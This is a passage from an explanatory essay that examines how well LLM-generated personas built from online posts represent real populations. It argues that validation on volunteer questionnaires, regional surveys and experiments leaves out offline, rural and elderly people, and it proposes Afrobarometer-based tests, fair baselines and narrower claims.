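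For comparison, Hu and colleagues' selected personas are still 0.162 away from the personality test-takers on the averaged Wasserstein distance and 0.286 on the Fréchet distance. Losing an entire group would be barely noticeable next to errors of that size. The effect on the energy distance is especially small because this form of the measure squares the group's share, which turns 5% into 0.25%.

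For someone who cares about the villagers, the worse simulation can even get the better total score. Suppose a rival simulation gets the villagers exactly right but puts everyone else 0.1 points too high. Its Wasserstein distance for the trait is 0.095, almost twice the 0.05 of the simulation without villagers. A researcher who picks the lower score will choose the simulation that is one point wrong about every villager. Scoring the villagers separately would show an error of one point for that simulation and zero for the rival.

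### Four questionnaires answered by volunteers

Hu and colleagues first test their personas against the IPIP personality answers, the same reference sample that guided the selection. They use the average of four of the distance measures to compare their personas with existing sets, including ones written by GPT-4o. Their figures also let readers compare the personas before and after selection.

| Model playing the personas | Reduction in error against the best rival set | Reduction against their own unselected personas |
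|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 38% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 10% |

A good score on the data used for selection is unsurprising, but the size of the improvement depends on which model plays the personas.

A harder test uses three questionnaires that were not used to select the personas. One measures how much people consider the future consequences of their actions, another measures perseverance, or "grit", and the Firstborn Personality Scale covers traits that are more common among firstborn children. The average error is 0.226 for the selected personas, 0.239 for the unselected personas and 0.337 for the best rival set.

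This is good evidence that personas written from people's posts answer more like real test-takers than most invented personas do. But the selection step adds little, since about 88% of the improvement over the best rival was already there before selection. In five repeated runs with 1,000 personas each, selection lowered the Fréchet distance on two of the three questionnaires but left it practically unchanged for grit (23.17 against 23.19, both multiplied by 100).

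The new questionnaires probably didn't bring in new kinds of people. The firstborn data come from the same website as the IPIP file. For the other two, Hu and colleagues cite only the papers that introduced the scales, in 1994 and 2007, and don't say who collected the answers. But one sample has only 15,034 responses from 144 countries, and the other only 4,270 from 111, which strongly suggests another online test open to anyone. If so, all four questionnaires rely on online volunteers, and the retired bus driver is equally unlikely to appear in any of them.

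Hu and colleagues also tried selecting personas with each of the smaller questionnaires instead of IPIP. The IPIP version did best on every held-out questionnaire, so the larger file is a better guide to how volunteers answer other tests. Comparing these four files can't show whether it is also a better guide to people who never take such tests.

Most of the significance tests on the repeated runs favour the selected personas, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of which personas the program drew. The tests don't measure who is missing from the human answers, and running the simulation more times wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

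Another check compares the correlations between traits in the simulated and real populations. In real data, for example, extraverted people may also tend to be calmer, and a good simulation should reproduce the strength of that link. The selected personas' correlations differ from the real ones by 0.365 on average, compared with 0.379 before selection and 0.436 for the best rival. This is the smallest error among the sets tested, but it is still large. An error of this size would turn a real correlation of 0.2 into about 0.57 or −0.17.

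### Thirteen countries and one school survey

The World Values Survey is more likely to include the missing groups because it interviews national samples of adults, mostly face to face, and can reach people who would never visit a personality website. The full data set that Hu and colleagues describe has 97,221 respondents from 66 countries and territories.

They tested on 13 of them, with 27% of the respondents:

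- China, Hong Kong, Japan, Macao, Mongolia, South Korea and Taiwan
- Canada, Mexico and the United States
- Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

None of the regions used for validation is in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South America, so validation leaves out most of the places where a majority or a large minority of people are offline. The samples from China, Mongolia and Mexico include many rural and poorer respondents, but scores for whole regions don't show how well the personas represent those respondents.

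The personas tailored to each region did better than every rival set. Hu and colleagues report an overall improvement of 19% over the best rival, AlignX, in an average that also includes the youth survey. Most measures in that average are around 1 or 2, but the regional Fréchet distances are around 20, so Fréchet distances account for 84% of the final figure. The regional results in the previous section showed that the Wasserstein distance was only 2% to 7% lower than with untailored personas.

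The instructions for tailoring the personas also work against minorities. For Hong Kong, the model must produce a worldview "representative of the general populace". For Germany it must give "typical views on family life", and for the United States "mainstream perspectives". A persona with typical views will often be close to the national average, which helps the total score. But a thousand typical Germans would not reflect the range of views in Germany, and the instructions discourage the model from producing, for example, an 80-year-old on a small pension with unusual views.

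The youth survey has a narrower target population of American high school students. It covers 20,103 of them, and the tailored personas clearly improved on the others there. But it includes only teenagers who are in school. A 16-year-old who has left to work or look after a relative isn't in the test data, and might well answer questions about drug use, violence and mental health differently from former classmates.

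### Experiments, games and online shopping

Hu and colleagues also tested whether matching personality answers helps predict what people do. It might not, since someone can describe herself as generous on a questionnaire and then keep all the money in an experiment.

The largest of these tests uses SocSci, a collection of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. The model receives a persona and the situation that a participant faced, and predicts the participant's answer. On an accuracy score that gives partial credit for near misses, the selected personas reached 0.721, compared with 0.693 for the best alternative. In the repeated runs, selection raised the score from 0.716 to 0.723, a small but consistent gain.

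The selected personas came closer to human behaviour than three rival sets in each of six behavioural games, such as dividing money with a stranger or deciding whether to trust one. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give away, their deviation from human behaviour was 1.53, compared with 1.75 for the next best set. The comparison doesn't include the unselected personas, so it can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of using real people's posts.

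In a further test, the selected personas correctly predicted 23.8% of customers' individual actions while shopping online, compared with 22.1% for the best alternative.

Together, these results are the best evidence for the pipeline. They cover choices as well as self-descriptions, and a method that only imitated the IPIP questionnaire would probably not have done best on all of them. But the SocSci participants come from a single country, and everyone in the shopping data is by definition an internet user. Success on these data gives a company some reason to try the personas on a question about its website, but gives the council much less reason to trust them on a question about the bank counter.

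### Results by sex, but not by age, income or residence

The appendices report results separately for men and women in the World Values Survey data from East Asia and North America, but none of the tests has results by age, income or rural residence. Other researchers' work with the same data shows that the survey records age group, education and whether people live in a town or a village, so filling part of this gap would take little work.

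Breaking the results down, even just by sex, can reveal errors that the regional totals hide. In North America, the tailored personas have a Wasserstein distance of 0.804 for men and 0.819 for women, but 0.774 for everyone together. In East Asia, the error is also larger for each sex than for the region as a whole. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out in the total, for example if simulated men are too religious and simulated women are not religious enough. Dividing the data also makes the samples smaller, which can raise the measured distance, so cancellation may not explain the whole difference.

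### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

A larger comparison found a more serious form of the same problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer ten questions from the General Social Survey and, for 63 countries, 16 from the World Values Survey. The models received each respondent's demographic details, including urban or rural residence for the World Values Survey.

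Most models reproduced the overall distributions well when asked for the probability of each answer. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023 for the American survey and, for three of the four models, between 0.037 and 0.046 for the international one.

The same models badly exaggerated how much a person's group determines their answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues calculated that a team using the simulated answers to find the group that holds an opinion most strongly would pick the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the survey and model. In up to 41% of cases in the World Values Survey, the team would also find large divisions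 between groups that hardly differ in reality.

Models can also miss a real difference. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares predictions registered in advance with answers that people gave later. Across 22 questions, the simulation ranked the average answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. It also predicted group differences on three of the four characteristics tested. But it showed almost no difference between city and county residents in how long they keep their windows open. The simulated gap was 0.07 standard deviations, while the real one was 0.41. Someone who checked only the correlation would have missed this error.

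### What two reviews found

Reviews of the field suggest that many tests don't report results by group. Of the 211 papers that Sen and colleagues examined, 20% reported only overall performance. The share was 30% among papers concluding that models represent people well and 10% among those concluding the opposite.

The papers that named no target population, 36% of the total, were especially likely to be positive, while only one of the nine that studied the world's population reached a favourable conclusion. This is partly because of how the reviewers classified papers. Many of the papers without a named population propose ways to reduce a model's biases, and the reviewers counted these as positive if the method worked, which doesn't require showing that the model represents anyone in particular. Even so, when nobody has specified who a test should include, the people most likely to be missing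 from the data are also easy to leave out of the test.

In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas, drawn from leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. They found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and 65% didn't discuss in the main text whether their personas were representative. Nineteen studies mentioned age as an attribute and five mentioned economic status. The studies commonly lacked comparisons between social groups or with a simple baseline.

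Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the task, the target population, the source of the personas, the realism of the setting, whether others can reproduce the work, and how far its results apply. It would help readers notice when a test leaves out old or rural people, but it can't supply those people's answers. A team could complete every item honestly and still have tested its personas only on internet users. Both reviews also cover more than simulated populations, and many of the studies concern chatbots that adapt to their users, where a representative set of people may matter less.

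### A test that could fail

An informative test needs answers from real people who are missing from blogs and online questionnaires. Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, is a good candidate because its interviewers visit people at home. *The Dispossessed* (2026), a study of land deals in Africa, describes Afrobarometer's samples as clustered national probability samples, which means that Afrobarometer randomly selects small areas and then people within them. Interviewers also ask how often people use the internet, so a researcher can separate offline respondents from online ones.

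The Demographic and Health Surveys, which visit randomly chosen households in many low- and middle-income countries, could add questions about health, family life and money to a validation test. They interview mainly women aged 15 to 49, so they are suitable for testing how well a simulation represents poor or rural women, but not old people.

*SimBench* includes Afrobarometer data from 39 countries and compares models' predictions with the answers of groups defined by residence, age, education or income. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that is no better than giving every answer the same probability scores 0. Across the benchmark's five large surveys, scores were on average 4.5 points lower when models predicted the answers of a specific income group instead of the whole population, 3.2 points lower for urban or rural residents, and 1.5 points lower for age groups. The drops would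 probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the benchmark deliberately uses those on which groups differ most.

SimBench tests what a model predicts for a named group, not whether a particular set of personas contains that group. It also defines groups by one characteristic at a time, because combined groups such as poor, rural people over 65 had too few respondents for reliable results. For Afrobarometer, it requires at least 300 people in a group.

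That minimum is sensible, because a random sample of 300 people has a margin of error of about 6 points on an evenly split question. Neighbours often resemble each other, so a clustered sample is less precise, and its margin might be closer to 8. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have only 120 members in a national survey of 2,400 people. A researcher would need to combine surveys from three such countries to reach 300, and would then have a result for the region instead of for any one country.

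The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people. If online and offline people give the same answers, a simulation built from online data will pass even if it contains no information about offline people. The test should therefore include questions on which an earlier round of the survey found large differences, perhaps about access to services, trust in officials or going without food. It should also include some on which the groups agree, to detect false differences in the simulation. Researchers should choose the questions before they run the simulation, or they may be tempted to keep only those on which it does well.

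The simulation then has to outperform a simple baseline, such as the group-average comparison described in the previous section. Chen and colleagues used a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. They built it from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. It predicted 39% of individual World Values Survey answers correctly, compared with 28% for the best model. The table had the advantage of using real answers to the same questions, which a researcher wouldn't have for an unsurveyed population.

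A fairer baseline for the missing groups would use only the answers of online people from the same country. Suppose 50% of online villagers and 30% of offline villagers agree with a statement. The baseline would predict 50% for the offline villagers, an error of 20 points. A simulation that predicts 47% beats the baseline but captures only 3 of the 20 points between the two groups. A researcher who reports only which prediction was closer would present this as a success.

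Another useful check is to ask the model directly what share of offline villagers agree. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) argues for comparing simulated respondents with such direct estimates, and for checking the difference between groups as well as each group's average. If one direct question gives as good an answer as 5,000 personas, the personas add expense but no information.

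The best test uses answers collected after the model was trained, because published survey results may be in its training text and the model could be repeating a correct figure from them. Interviewing has problems too, as Laajaj and colleagues found with personality questions, so simple factual questions would be a safer start than five-point scales about character.

### What the test would cost

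Much of this is affordable. Afrobarometer's data are free to download, and a team that can afford to have a model answer one questionnaire as 5,000 personas can afford a second. The remaining work is mostly matching question wording, defining the groups and publishing a table. For a paper that already uses the World Values Survey, adding results by age and residence might take a few days.

New interviews cost far more, mainly because rare groups are hard to find. If poor, elderly villagers are 5% of adults, an interviewer needs to contact about 6,000 randomly chosen adults to find 300 of them. At an invented price of $20 a visit, that would cost $120,000, not including analysis. Working only in districts where the group makes up 20% of adults would cut the number of contacts to 1,500 and the cost to $30,000, but the results would describe only group members in those districts, who might differ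 from those elsewhere.

A small research team could reasonably decide that $30,000 is too much for one paper. But for a government that plans to close rural clinics based on a simulation, that is little compared with the cost of closing the wrong ones.

### Claiming less

A team that can't test its personas on offline people can instead limit its claim to internet users. This takes no extra work and suits many uses. For example, a company testing a new sign-up page doesn't need to simulate people who will never see it.

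"Internet users" is still too broad a label for the pipeline described here, because most people online have never written six long posts in English or taken a personality test for fun. The IPIP comparison supports a claim about English-speaking volunteers on a personality website, and the other tests extend it to some American experiments and, less firmly, to national averages in 13 countries and territories. A claim about all internet users would need a random sample of them, including those who only watch videos and write to their families.

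Hu and colleagues acknowledge the gaps in their sources in a limitations section, but many readers will see only the abstract, where they refer to "real-world population diversity" and propose the method for policy applications. The gaps would be better stated in the data set's name or the first line of its description, where a council official looking for a cheap alternative to a survey would see them.
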